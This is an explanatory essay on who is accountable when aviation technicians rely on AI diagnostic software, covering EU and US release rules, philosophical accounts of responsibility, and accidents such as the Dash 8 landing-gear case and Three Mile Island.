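# Accountability for safety-critical decisions when technicians and AI diagnostic systems share fault-finding work

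## How technicians and diagnostic systems find faults together

Fault-finding means tracing a symptom in a machine to the part or condition that causes it, then confirming that the repair worked. Technicians who maintain aircraft, trucks and other safety-critical machines do more and more of this work with diagnostic systems, which are software that detects, predicts or ranks possible faults. The simplest are self-tests inside a single electronic unit, and the newest are language models that answer questions about the maintenance manual. Whatever the software contributes, the job ends when a named person signs a release, which has legal force, stating that the maintenance meets the required standard and the machine may return to service.

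If the software names the wrong part, the technician replaces it, and the machine later fails, people disagree about who should be held accountable. Some would hold the technician who signed off the work accountable. Others would hold the maintenance organisation accountable, which employs the technicians, chooses the diagnostic system and sets the working conditions. Others would look to the supplier, which builds, trains or updates the system, and to the authority that oversees its use. Some philosophers think certain failures of this kind leave nobody fairly to blame, and there are also proposals to divide responsibility before the work starts. Much depends on what each party could have known and done at each stage of the job.

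### From symptom to signature

A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Troubleshooting Theory and Practice*, starts the process when a malfunction comes to the technician's attention. The technician judges how it affects the aircraft's fitness to fly, and when and where to correct it. Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1*, chart the repair process from there. With the software added, a typical job runs as follows:

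1. A pilot notices a symptom, or a warning comes on, and someone enters it in the technical logbook. Predictive software can start the process earlier, before there is a symptom to notice.
2. The technician reads the fault codes, short messages that an onboard computer stores when a reading falls outside its limits.
3. From the codes, the manufacturer's documents and the aircraft's history, the technician works out which parts or connections could be the cause. Some software ranks these candidates.
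4. Tests separate one candidate from another. The technician might measure a resistance, or raise and lower the landing gear on jacks while watching the sensor readings. A language-model assistant may propose the next test.
5. The technician repairs or replaces the suspect part.
6. A further test, often the machine's own self-test, should confirm that the fault has gone.
7. An authorised person, often the same technician, signs the release.

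The removed part then goes to a repair shop, which often finds nothing wrong with it. Khan and colleagues report that most avionics engineers put the rate of "no fault found" at between 30 and 50 per cent for any given system, though this is an estimate from experience and is more than a decade old. When the shop finds no fault, the part may have been sound while the real fault stayed in the aircraft, or it may have a fault that the bench test cannot reproduce because it appears only in flight, under vibration or cold.

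### What the software does

Built-in tests are the oldest kind of diagnostic system. *DHC-8-402 Dash 8 Q400, G-JEDU* (2019), an accident report from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes one on a turboprop airliner. An electronic unit reads 20 proximity sensors on the landing gear, each containing a coil whose inductance rises when a metal target comes close. For the sensors that detect whether the nose gear has locked, the unit treats 8.055 to 9.9 millihenries as "near" and 7.1 to 7.73 as "far". A reading below 7.1 or above 9.9 that lasts for roughly a second produces a fault code. The unit also logs a fault if a sensor stays in the wrong state for several seconds while the gear is moving. Engineers fixed these limits in advance, and the unit uses no machine learning. The codes don't pinpoint the fault, because "open" or "short" can mean a problem in either the sensor or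 its wiring.

Predictive alerts work from trends. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that a slight rise in engine vibration may not justify action by itself, but can justify an inspection if similar aircraft showed the same pattern before a failure. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), Sindewald, Latini and Rice, engineers at Boeing, which provides such alerts to airlines, describe an alert for a 737 MAX valve that controls the air used to cool hot air drawn from the engine. Most of the valve failures came from a tearing seal. The first alert used recorded flight data to detect the start of a tear before it set off a maintenance light, but the data took a day or two to arrive and process. A later version works in real time. The valve's supplier has since changed the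 design, which makes the alert obsolete on modified valves, and Boeing is switching it off for airlines that have reported the change. An airline that fits the new valve without reporting it could presumably keep receiving warnings about a seal problem that the new design largely removed.

Once there is a fault to explain, ranking software compares the aircraft's current behaviour with thousands of past maintenance events and suggests the most likely causes, according to AviTrader's *Is AI Troubleshooting a Genuine Gamechanger for Aircraft Maintenance?*, an unsigned trade article that gives no performance figures. Such software usually relies on supervised learning, which Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) define in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* as training on examples that carry the correct output. In maintenance, that output is normally the cause given in the repair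 record, which may be wrong or lack detail. On the Dash 8, for instance, the manufacturer told the AAIB that nobody tracks the landing-gear sensor harnesses (the bundled wires) individually, and that operators with a problem tend to throw the harness away and fit another. Software trained on such records would have little evidence that wiring fails.

One of the two main uses of language models in fault-finding is reading maintenance records. At TUI Airline, a model translates free-text logbook entries into English, and other software corrects the system codes and component names. The program then looks for recurring defects, by default three in ten days on one aircraft. *Transforming repetitive defect detection at TUI Airline with Artificial Intelligence* (Kropp and Graesch, 2025) describes the system, but it is not an independent assessment, because Kropp works for the airline and Graesch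 for the supplier, Lufthansa Technik. They are also looking into whether the absence of a repeat entry could identify repairs that worked, which would give better examples to learn from than records showing only that someone changed a part.

The other use is advice in conversation, for which there is independent evidence. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) turned 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer's documents into 1,676 conversations between an operator and an assistant. Ten language models were given the flowchart and asked for one next step at a time. When the operator's report matched a branch of the chart, the models chose the right step 70 to 85 per cent of the time. In half of the conversations, the operator also said something the chart did not cover, such as a symptom with no branch. The models had been told to abstain when nothing matched,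 and the correct response was to say that the chart did not cover it, ask a question or refer the matter upwards. Instead, 16 to 67 per cent of the replies, depending on the model, named a real step from the chart that did not apply. Only 2 to 9 per cent named an invented step. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better, and it covered factory equipment, not aircraft. Still, a technician who checks the advice by looking up the step may not catch an inapplicable one, because it does appear in the manual.

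### Three ways to be wrong

A diagnostic system can be wrong in three ways. It can give no warning when the machine has a fault (a missed fault), give a warning when nothing is wrong (a false alarm), or warn of a real fault but name the wrong cause.

Designers can usually reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The Dash 8 unit's filters, for example, ignore some brief disturbances so that a momentary flicker does not ground an aircraft, and the landing gear's manufacturer told the AAIB that some intermittent failures may escape detection as a result. When there are too many alarms, people stop attending to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most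 of them unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them and did not notice when the machine was set to give an overdose.

Engineers measure the balance with two ratios:

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = faults that triggered an alert ÷ all faults

False alarms lower precision and missed faults lower recall. Naming the wrong cause may lower neither, unless evaluators count an alert as correct only when the named part was faulty. Checking this takes effort, since someone has to follow the removed part to the repair shop and match the result to the alert. Sindewald and colleagues propose an easier first screen that rates an alert by how often airlines accept it and complete the work. They reserve precision and recall for the alerts that score worst. But an alert that technicians regularly act on passes this screen even if the parts they remove are not faulty.

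Misdiagnosed faults are an old problem in aviation. Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005) describes technicians who remove a flight computer because it shows a fault, when another unit has caused the problem. The fault code is accurate in the sense that the problem appeared in the flight computer.

### The sensor case

In an invented example, the sensor case, an airliner's crew reports a landing-gear warning for the third time in ten days. The warning has cleared by itself each time. That night a diagnostic system compares the fault code and the aircraft's history with past repairs and lists three possible causes: a proximity sensor at 60 per cent, the electronic unit that reads the sensor at 25, and the wiring between them at 15. The technician replaces the sensor, the built-in test passes, the technician signs the release, and the aircraft leaves in the morning. The real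 cause is a chafed wire that loses contact only at certain points in the gear's travel. A week later the wire loses contact again, the nose gear jams, and two passengers are hurt in the landing.

The built-in test worked, but it checked the new sensor while the gear was still and the wire was making contact. The ranking may also have been accurate. If the 60 per cent figure is right, four in ten technicians who see this list and replace the first item will still leave the real fault in place.

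A real accident came close to this, although no AI was involved. On 1 November 2017 the landing gear of the Dash 8 in the AAIB report failed to retract. A contracted maintenance organisation consulted the manufacturer, checked the proximity sensors and other parts, and raised and lowered the gear without reproducing the fault. It replaced a door and the actuator that moves it, and returned the aircraft to service. Nine days later the nose gear jammed in its bay, and the crew landed at Belfast without it. Two of the 53 passengers had minor injuries. Investigators traced the fault to a broken wire about 15 centimetres from one sensor. The wire had failed from fatigue because someone had secured the harness with a rigid cable tie that stopped it flexing. Loose strands could still bridge the break, so the signal came and went. The monitoring unit had logged faults for this sensor on 1 November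 but logged none on the accident flight. The sensor later passed its standard test.

This fault went undetected at the confirmation step. When the investigators first cycled the gear ten times, it stalled three times, but not in the first two cycles. If every cycle had an independent three-in-ten chance of stalling, the probability of *n* clean cycles in a row would be 0.7ⁿ, or about 49 per cent for two cycles, 17 per cent for five and 3 per cent for ten. These figures are only a guide, because the fault may have behaved differently nine days earlier, but they show why the number of cycles matters. The maintenance organisation had not recorded how many it ran. After replacing the sensor and its harness, the investigators ran 40 more cycles without a stall.

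Several parties contributed to the outcome in the sensor case:

- The technician replaced the first-ranked part, did not test the wiring, took the built-in test as confirmation and signed.
- The maintenance organisation bought the ranking system, staffed the night shift and decided what counts as a sufficient test after a recurring warning.
- The supplier chose the repair records that the system learned from, and the way the screen presents the three causes.
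- The authority approved the organisation's procedures, which covered the built-in test and did not mention the ranking.

One could add whoever first routed the wire. In the Dash 8 accident, the history goes back further, because the manufacturer's drawings and manual were inconsistent about how to route the harness, and one illustration was wrong.

### Four senses of responsibility

To say that any of these parties was "responsible" can mean at least four things.

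Anything that contributed to a result is causally responsible for it, including the wire, the ranking, the test and the signature. Causal responsibility does not imply blame, so it can apply to an object such as a wire.

Moral responsibility means being a fair target of blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the two conditions that philosophers usually require. The control condition is that the person had enough freedom and influence over what happened. A technician with no time to trace the wiring, or no power to keep the aircraft on the ground, had less control. The knowledge condition is that the person was aware of the right things, and the entry distinguishes awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. In the sensor case, the technician knew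 that they were replacing a sensor but not that they were sending out an aircraft with a damaged wire. They had some awareness of an alternative, since wiring was third on the list.

Ignorance does not always excuse a technician's mistake. If the manual calls for a wiring check after a recurring warning and the technician never opened it, most philosophers would ask whether the ignorance was itself blameworthy, but they disagree about what would make it so. On a strict view, which the philosopher Michael Zimmerman defends, the technician must have known at the time that leaving the manual shut was wrong. Otherwise, blame depends on finding an earlier lapse that the technician committed knowingly, and there may not be one. Others ask only whether the technician could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The choice matters a great deal in practice because people tend to accept a machine's output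 instead of checking other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. People who do this rarely think of it as wrong at the time, so the strict view would excuse most of them. On the looser view, investigators would examine training, workload, and what a competent colleague would have checked in the same circumstances.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public bodies in mind, especially those of the European Union, but the definition applies easily to fault-finding. The technician may have to explain the repair to an employer and to the licensing authority, and the supplier may have to explain the ranking to a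 court. All seven elements of Bovens's definition must be present, so publishing information is not enough, and a diagnostic system's log is evidence for an account but not an account itself. The consequences need only be possible, so a technician can be accountable for a repair, explain it and receive no blame. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws on Bovens to argue that accountability does not automatically stay with the human when software takes over part of the work. Somebody has to set up the relationship, and they can do so with a company as well as with a person.

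Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of the usual case, where liability involves fault. It has three conditions: the act caused the harm; the person was at fault because they made harm unduly likely, on purpose or through negligence; and the harm was of the kind the act made likely. The third condition is easy to meet in the sensor case, because releasing an aircraft with an undiagnosed gear fault makes a bad landing more likely. The parties would argue about the second. Liability rules vary by country, and a court may order a company to compensate the passengers even when no individual is morally to blame.

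With this many contributors, investigators have to decide whom to hold accountable. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways around it. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top and leave the rest to internal discipline, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person on what they contributed. Bovens considers the last approach by far the most morally adequate and notes that it is typical of the professions, as when a disciplinary tribunal examines one doctor's part in a medical error. It is also demanding, because the tribunal has to establish what that person did and could have known, an inquiry that a court can skip if it treats the organisation as the actor.

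## The case for holding the signing technician accountable

On this view, whoever signs the release should answer for the diagnosis, whether it came from a manual, a colleague or an AI system. In the most defensible version, technicians don't have to be right every time, but they must have good enough grounds for the repair when they sign and be able to explain them afterwards. A diagnostic system can supply some of those grounds, as a pressure gauge does, but the technician still has to judge whether the grounds are sufficient.

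### What the signature certifies

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (European Commission, 2014) defines certifying staff as the people "responsible for the release of an aircraft or a component after maintenance". For line maintenance, which includes most overnight repairs between flights, a maintenance organisation must have certifying staff with a suitable licence under Part-66, the annex on licensing. Category B1 is mainly for mechanical systems and B2 for avionics. The employer must also authorise the licence holder to sign. In the heavier checks on large aircraft, B1 and B2 staff confirm that each task meets the standard, and then a category C licence holder, who may not have done any of the work, signs for the whole check.

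Point 145.A.50 sets the conditions for release. Certifying staff issue the certificate "on behalf of the organisation", so the employer shares responsibility for it. The current opening, reproduced in Sofema Aviation Services' *Considerations Related to Forthcoming Changes to EASA Part 145.A.50*, allows release when "that certifying staff has verified" that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, following its own procedures, and there are "no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety". The parallel British rule, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025), uses "when it has been verified", which doesn't specify who must do the verifying. The EU wording therefore gives more support to a personal duty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/100* (2026), which has applied since August,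 changed other parts of the regulation but not this rule.

The American rules are in eCFR's *Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*. Section 43.7 allows certificated mechanics to approve an aircraft for return to service, but it also allows repair stations, manufacturers and airlines to do so. Under section 43.9, the record of satisfactory work must carry the signature and certificate number of whoever approved it, although airlines keep their records under separate rules. Section 43.13 requires technicians to follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and to leave what they worked on "at least equal to its original or properly altered condition".

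Section 43.9 also limits the signature, which approves return to service "only for the work performed". In the sensor case, that work was replacing a sensor, which the technician may have done perfectly. A lawyer could argue that the signature covered only the new sensor. In the EU, much would depend on what the customer had ordered. An order to replace the sensor is complete once the new one is installed and tested, but an order to fix a recurring warning is not complete while the wire is still chafed. The chafed wire was also not a "known" non-compliance.

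The two sets of rules mainly require that technicians do the work properly and, in the EU, that the signatory verifies it. Neither requires the signatory to guarantee that the diagnosis is correct. None of these provisions relaxes the main requirements when software suggested the repair.

### Why one named person should answer

One argument for holding the signatory accountable is that people check more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Ray (2025), in *AI Considerations*, a set of slides on the website of New Zealand's aviation authority, gives "The tool suggested it" as an example of how responsibility spreads until nobody holds it, and recommends a clear chain of decisions back to humans. *AI in Civil Aviation*, a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), also warns that if pilots share decisions with an AI system, uncertainty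 about liability may lead people to protect themselves rather than make the best decision. Both are warnings from practitioners, and neither includes measurements. Whether technicians who do check can catch a wrong diagnosis is a separate, empirical question.

The signatory can also keep the aircraft on the ground by withholding the certificate that EU certifying staff must issue before flight. A technician who doubts the diagnostic system's ranking can ask for another test before signing, even without knowing the right answer. The technician has also seen the repair more closely than any supplier or manager elsewhere.

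Finally, the signature gives investigators a starting point. When many people contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, but the release record identifies one person who can describe what was on the screen, which tests they ran and why they stopped. EU maintenance organisations must keep the detailed records for three years. After speaking to the technician, investigators can turn to the manager who staffed the shift or the supplier that designed the ranking. The danger is that they stop at the technician, and prosecutors have sometimes charged individual engineers after accidents.

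Professional bodies and companies restated this position in 2026. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026), which concerns engineers in general, says responsibility for signing off work is personal and "cannot be delegated to tools or systems". It advises engineers to treat AI outputs as preliminary and verify them. *AI Advises, Humans Decide*, from GA Telesis, a company that sells aircraft parts and maintenance, makes the same point about aviation, where a release depends on a qualified individual's "name, license, and professional reputation". A company has an obvious interest in holding an individual accountable, although GA Telesis also mentions the maintenance organisation alongside the person.

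The technicians' own representatives also accept this accountability. Aircraft Engineers International (AEI), which represents licensed engineers worldwide, and the Aircraft Mechanics Fraternal Association (AMFA), a North American union with more than 6,800 members, issued a joint statement at the close of AEI's annual congress in Nashville in October 2026. According to the statement, which appears in full in GreatReporter's *Airlines*, the person who releases an aircraft "carries personal and legal accountability for that decision", and schedule pressure must never override that person's judgement. The statement is about staffing and does not mention AI. The two organisations cite the responsibility of signing to argue for better pay, paid training and improved conditions on night shifts. They treat accountability as part of a bargain in which the technician answers for the release and the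 employer provides the conditions for a sound decision.

The American engineers' society NSPE wants to extend this idea beyond the signatory and hold people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. If that happened, the person who built the ranking would also have professional duties, and the signing technician would no longer be the only one working under a licence.

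### Control and knowledge in the sensor case

The technician in the sensor case has to explain the release, which makes them accountable in Bovens's sense. Blame is harder to settle because it depends on how much they knew and could control.

Some arithmetic helps with control. Suppose the ranking was accurate, there was only one fault, and the new sensor was sound. Before any test, the chance that the real fault was still in the aircraft was 40 per cent. Let *m* be the probability that a test misses a fault that is still there. After a pass, the chance that the fault remains is:

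0.4*m* ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*m*)

If the built-in test would have passed whatever the cause, *m* is 1 and the answer is still 40 per cent, because the pass is no evidence that the diagnosis was right. Suppose instead that the technician raises and lowers the gear on jacks, and the fault would show up in three cycles out of ten, as on the Dash 8. Five clean cycles bring the chance down to about 10 per cent, and ten bring it to about 2 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the technician could have removed most of the risk without knowing where the fault was.

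They could do so only if the jacks, hangar space and enough hours were available that night. If not, the technician could still have declined to sign, which is also a form of control, though one that is harder to use.

A competent colleague who saw the history of the warnings and noticed that wiring was on the list would probably have suspected a loose or damaged connection. The technician also knew that the gear had not moved during the test. If blame requires only that the technician could reasonably have foreseen the harm, there is a fair case for assigning the technician some blame. That case would be much weaker if the screen had shown only an instruction to replace the sensor.

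Zimmerman's stricter view, which requires a knowing lapse, would probably excuse the technician, because the organisation's approved procedure accepted the built-in test. The signature may narrow the gap between the two views a little, because technicians have to consider whether they have verified the work before they sign. A technician who knows they skipped a required check can't plead ignorance. But one who sincerely believes the procedure is good enough can sign honestly and still be wrong.

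### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to holding the signing technician accountable is that it can put the blame on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

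Elish develops the argument from accidents, starting with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. A backup supply failed because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

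Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers who gave them misleading information, and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

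Her second accident is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. Neither pilot could feel the other's movements through the controls, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had known about the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The French investigators listed training and system feedback among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

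Elish traces this partly to the rules. For decades, American regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as software has taken over most of the flying. Regulators also certify an autopilot as a separate piece of equipment. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although researchers have long found that people handle such sudden handovers badly. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed.

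The same reasoning applies to the sensor case. The built-in test worked as designed, and the ranking may have been accurate. If investigators ask only whether each component met its specification, only the technician can have failed. Elish insists that this is more than scapegoating, because nobody has to set out to blame the technician. The way regulators and companies have divided up the system is enough to produce that result.

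She does not think the operator always gets the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. In her account, the operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the machine had failed to do what its designers intended. The story also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident is public at once and the equipment has performed as designed.

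Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they show that the pattern can occur, not how common it is. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability, though she suspects that those perceptions influence official reports. One of her later examples is closer to a release signature. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a driver click the turn signal to "sign off" on a lane change chosen by the car. The driver would have had almost no opportunity to examine the software's decision before confirming it.

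### What a real power to refuse requires

Someone who defends holding the signatory accountable can reply that technicians are better placed than any of these operators because they can refuse to sign. On Flight 447, the crew had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash, and doing nothing would not have saved them. An aircraft in a hangar is safe for as long as the technician withholds the signature. Bret Oestreich, AMFA's president, says in the joint statement that aircraft "do not leave the ground" without it. It is therefore fair to question a signatory who had a real chance to stop the flight and did not take it, unlike a scapegoat, who is blamed for an event they could not prevent.

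This is a good reply, but it depends on the chance being real. Elish notes that the Three Mile Island operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. Formal authority to refuse is of little use to a technician in the same position. Some faults give no reason for suspicion at all, so a technician with the power to refuse would not know to use it.

The technician first needs time. Ten gear cycles on jacks take much longer than a built-in test, and tracing an intermittent fault through a wiring harness can take longer still. EU maintenance organisations must plan staffing hours and have a procedure for reassessing the work when fewer people are available than planned. These rules should protect the time for a proper check, but Miller et al. describe a shortage of technicians, projected to last another twenty years, that leaves those on the job with more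 work and less help. They warn that the resulting fatigue and stress can lead to poor decisions. A technician who has to clear four aircraft before morning may be free to refuse any of them but not have time to check each one properly.

Access to data matters as much. In the sensor case, the technician would need the records of the two earlier warnings, the full list of causes with their percentages, and to know roughly how often the first-ranked cause had proved correct. They would also need to know that the built-in test can't detect a wire that loses contact only when the gear moves. IFALPA similarly asks that pilots be able to see how an AI system selected its options and how confident it is in each. The EU release rule already refers to the "availability and use of the maintenance data", but that doesn't obviously cover a supplier's figures on the accuracy of its rankings.

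Protection from schedule pressure is the hardest of these to guarantee. It has to cover refusals based on doubt, since a technician who waits for proof of a defect will sign off most of the aircraft that turn out to be defective. It also has to stop a manager from simply asking someone else to sign. Recording the reason for each refusal would help, because the next signatory would have to address it. American rules provide wording for this after certain inspections, where the inspector can withhold approval and give the owner a signed list of defects. Section 43.9 has no equivalent for an ordinary repair, so a refusal may leave little record beyond a missing signature.

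EU rules offer an option between signing and refusing. When an organisation can't complete all the work ordered, it may release the aircraft within its approved limitations if the certificate records what is incomplete. The European Commission's regulation also requires the organisation to run an internal scheme for reporting errors, near misses and cases where staff could not follow procedures. Technicians will use it to report their own doubts only if they trust their employer not to punish them, and a just culture is meant to create that trust.

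Individual technicians can't provide any of this for themselves. Their employer sets the length of the shift, chooses the diagnostic system and decides what happens to someone who delays a morning departure.

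## The case for holding the maintenance organisation accountable

The maintenance organisation makes many of the decisions that shape a repair before the technician arrives. It chooses the diagnostic system and staffs the shift, and it usually decides how strong an alert must be before anyone acts on it and whether a second person checks the result. People who want the organisation held accountable before the technician argue that these decisions affect every job, whereas a technician controls only their own work on the aircraft in front of them.

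The organisation can also know more than an individual technician. Suppose a diagnostic system produces 200 rankings a year like the one in the sensor case, and its 60 per cent figure is accurate. If technicians replace the first-ranked part each time, about 80 of those repairs will leave the real fault in place. Each technician sees only a few of these jobs, and most of those repairs will have worked. Someone has to collect results from the whole fleet to notice the 80 failures, and the organisation decides whether anyone does.

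### Active errors and latent conditions

This argument usually relies on the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active errors and latent conditions. An active error is a mistake or violation by someone working directly with the system, such as a technician or pilot. A latent condition is a weakness that was already there, such as a short-staffed shift or a test that can't detect a certain fault. Latent conditions usually come from decisions by managers, designers or procedure writers, and may do no harm for years until they combine with an active error. In the sensor case, the active error was releasing the aircraft with a chafed wire, and the latent condition was a procedure under which a test done without moving the gear was enough after a recurring landing-gear warning.

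*An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, adapts Reason's model to maintenance. Investigators start with what the technician did, then look at local conditions such as fatigue, the controls that should have prevented or caught the error, and the organisation's policies and spending. A technician may use the wrong tool because the company never bought the right one. Time pressure, one of the most common reasons for breaking procedures, may come from poor planning or low staffing.

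Hobbs's strongest example is an Eastern Airlines flight from Miami to Nassau in 1983. All three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 leaked oil and stopped. The crew restarted one at about 4,000 feet and landed without injuries. The night before, two mechanics had replaced a device in each engine that detects metal particles in the oil, and none of the new ones had its rubber seals. The mechanics normally collected these parts from the foreman's office, but that night it had none, so one of them went to the stock room. The parts there carried tags marking them as fit for use, and in his experience such parts always came with seals. After fitting them, the mechanics turned each engine on its starter for about ten seconds, the standard check for leaks, and saw none.

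The airline had had 12 incidents involving these seals and detectors in the previous 20 months. Each time, managers concluded that the mechanics, not the procedure, were at fault, and responded with discipline and training. The two mechanics should have looked for the seals. But the managers had investigated 12 similar incidents, so they had much better reason to change the procedure, and they had the power to do it.

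In another accident Hobbs describes, the organisation and the individual share the blame more evenly. In 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet and the pilot was partly sucked through the gap. A shift manager had fitted the windscreen overnight with bolts about 0.66 millimetres too narrow. The shift was short-staffed, the work stand gave him a poor view, and the manual required neither a pressure check nor a second inspection. However, he had not checked the manual thoroughly, and he ignored a stores supervisor who tried to tell him the correct bolt size. Hobbs writes that technicians must still take responsibility for their actions, and the organisational causes don't excuse ignoring the supervisor's advice.

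Hobbs chose these accidents to illustrate the model and does not estimate how many errors have mainly organisational causes. Investigators may also find such causes too easily. Managers decide most things about a workplace, so an investigator who keeps asking why will nearly always arrive at a management decision. To find the organisation at fault, the investigator also has to show that it could reasonably have decided differently.

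Reason's model is often drawn as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this treats failures as random, when the risk depends on how the parts of the whole system interact. A short-staffed night, for instance, leaves less time for both the repair and the check that should catch a bad repair. They also criticise approaches to AI safety that push responsibility onto front-line developers and users. In the sensor case, the organisation decided that a ranking and a built-in test were enough when used together.

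### Duties under Part-145

EU law already places much of this accountability on the maintenance organisation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1963* (2021) revised Part-145, the rules for approved maintenance organisations, and makes each organisation responsible for the maintenance it performs under its approval. The EU's AI Act separately sets duties for companies that use certain high-risk AI systems.

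Every organisation must appoint an accountable manager with the corporate authority to finance the work and provide the necessary resources. *Annex II (Part-145)*, which combines the rules with guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains that this manager is normally the chief executive, who need not be a technical expert. Anyone else in the role must have direct access to the chief executive and enough funding. An accountable manager who controls the budget can't easily claim that the night shift was understaffed for reasons beyond their control.

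The organisation must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the measures work. EASA's *145.A.75 Privileges of the organisation*, another part of the same guidance, suggests safety reviews when an organisation introduces new equipment or technology. It also calls for a documented process to identify changes that could harm safety. Both provisions seem to cover a new diagnostic system. Under the guidance, people can delegate responsibility but not accountability. An accountable manager could therefore ask the safety manager to review the software but would still have to answer for the result.

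Planners must take fatigue into account, and managers must tell the accountable manager if available hours fall more than 25 per cent short over a month. One short-staffed night would not reach that threshold, but the procedure for short-staffed shifts would still apply. The organisation must also assess technicians before they work unsupervised, and certifying staff must be able to tell when an aircraft should not be released. They must repeat their training every two years, and it must cover "relevant technologies". For a technician who works from an AI system's rankings, that should include how often the first-ranked cause is wrong.

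The duty to check critical work may not catch a wrong diagnosis. After any critical maintenance task, the organisation must use an error-capturing method, such as an inspection by a second qualified person. Aerossurance's *Critical Maintenance Tasks* quotes the EU definition, which covers a task that involves assembling or disturbing a part, if an error "during its performance" could directly endanger the flight. Replacing a landing-gear sensor may or may not meet this definition. Even if it does, a second person who inspected the new sensor would have found it correctly installed, because the error was in the diagnosis and the definition concerns errors in carrying out the task.

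Organisations can choose a better check. Under the UK CAA's version of the guidance, *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, they define their own error-capturing methods. These must suit the work and may combine an inspection with a functional test. Hobbs ranks functional tests, which show whether a system works, above duplicate inspections, and ranks both above technicians checking their own work. However, the UK CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* allows a person to reinspect their own task when unforeseen circumstances leave nobody else available.

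A second person also helps less if they start from the same mistake. If two people each miss a wrong diagnosis half the time and judge it independently, both will miss it a quarter of the time, but that could rise to close to half if the second relies on the same ranking and built-in test as the first. In 2003 a Beech 1900D crashed after take-off in North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. The aircraft was overloaded, and its incorrectly adjusted controls restricted how far the pilots could lower the nose. According to Hobbs, the inspector who approved the work had been training the mechanic to do it, and both had misunderstood the same procedure.

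### An employer's liability for negligence

In many legal systems, employers must pay for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Common-law lawyers call this vicarious liability. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and can insure against its risks, while an individual technician could rarely afford to compensate an injured passenger. German tort law, by contrast, lets employers avoid paying if they prove that they selected and supervised the employee with proper care.

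The passengers in the sensor case would probably claim from the airline first, because the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes airlines liable for passenger injuries in accidents on international flights. The airline could then try to recover the money from the maintenance organisation. If it relied on vicarious liability, it would have to show that the technician was negligent. A court might decide that the technician followed an approved procedure and did what a competent colleague would have done, and the claim would then fail.

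The airline could instead argue that the organisation itself was negligent, perhaps because it accepted a test that could not detect an intermittent fault. This fits the argument for organisational accountability better, because it doesn't depend on first blaming the technician. It also avoids a difficulty with contract workers, since the organisation may not be liable for their negligence if the law treats them as independent. Subcontracting does not remove the organisation's regulatory duties under Part-145, which requires an organisation that subcontracts maintenance under its own approval to ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements.

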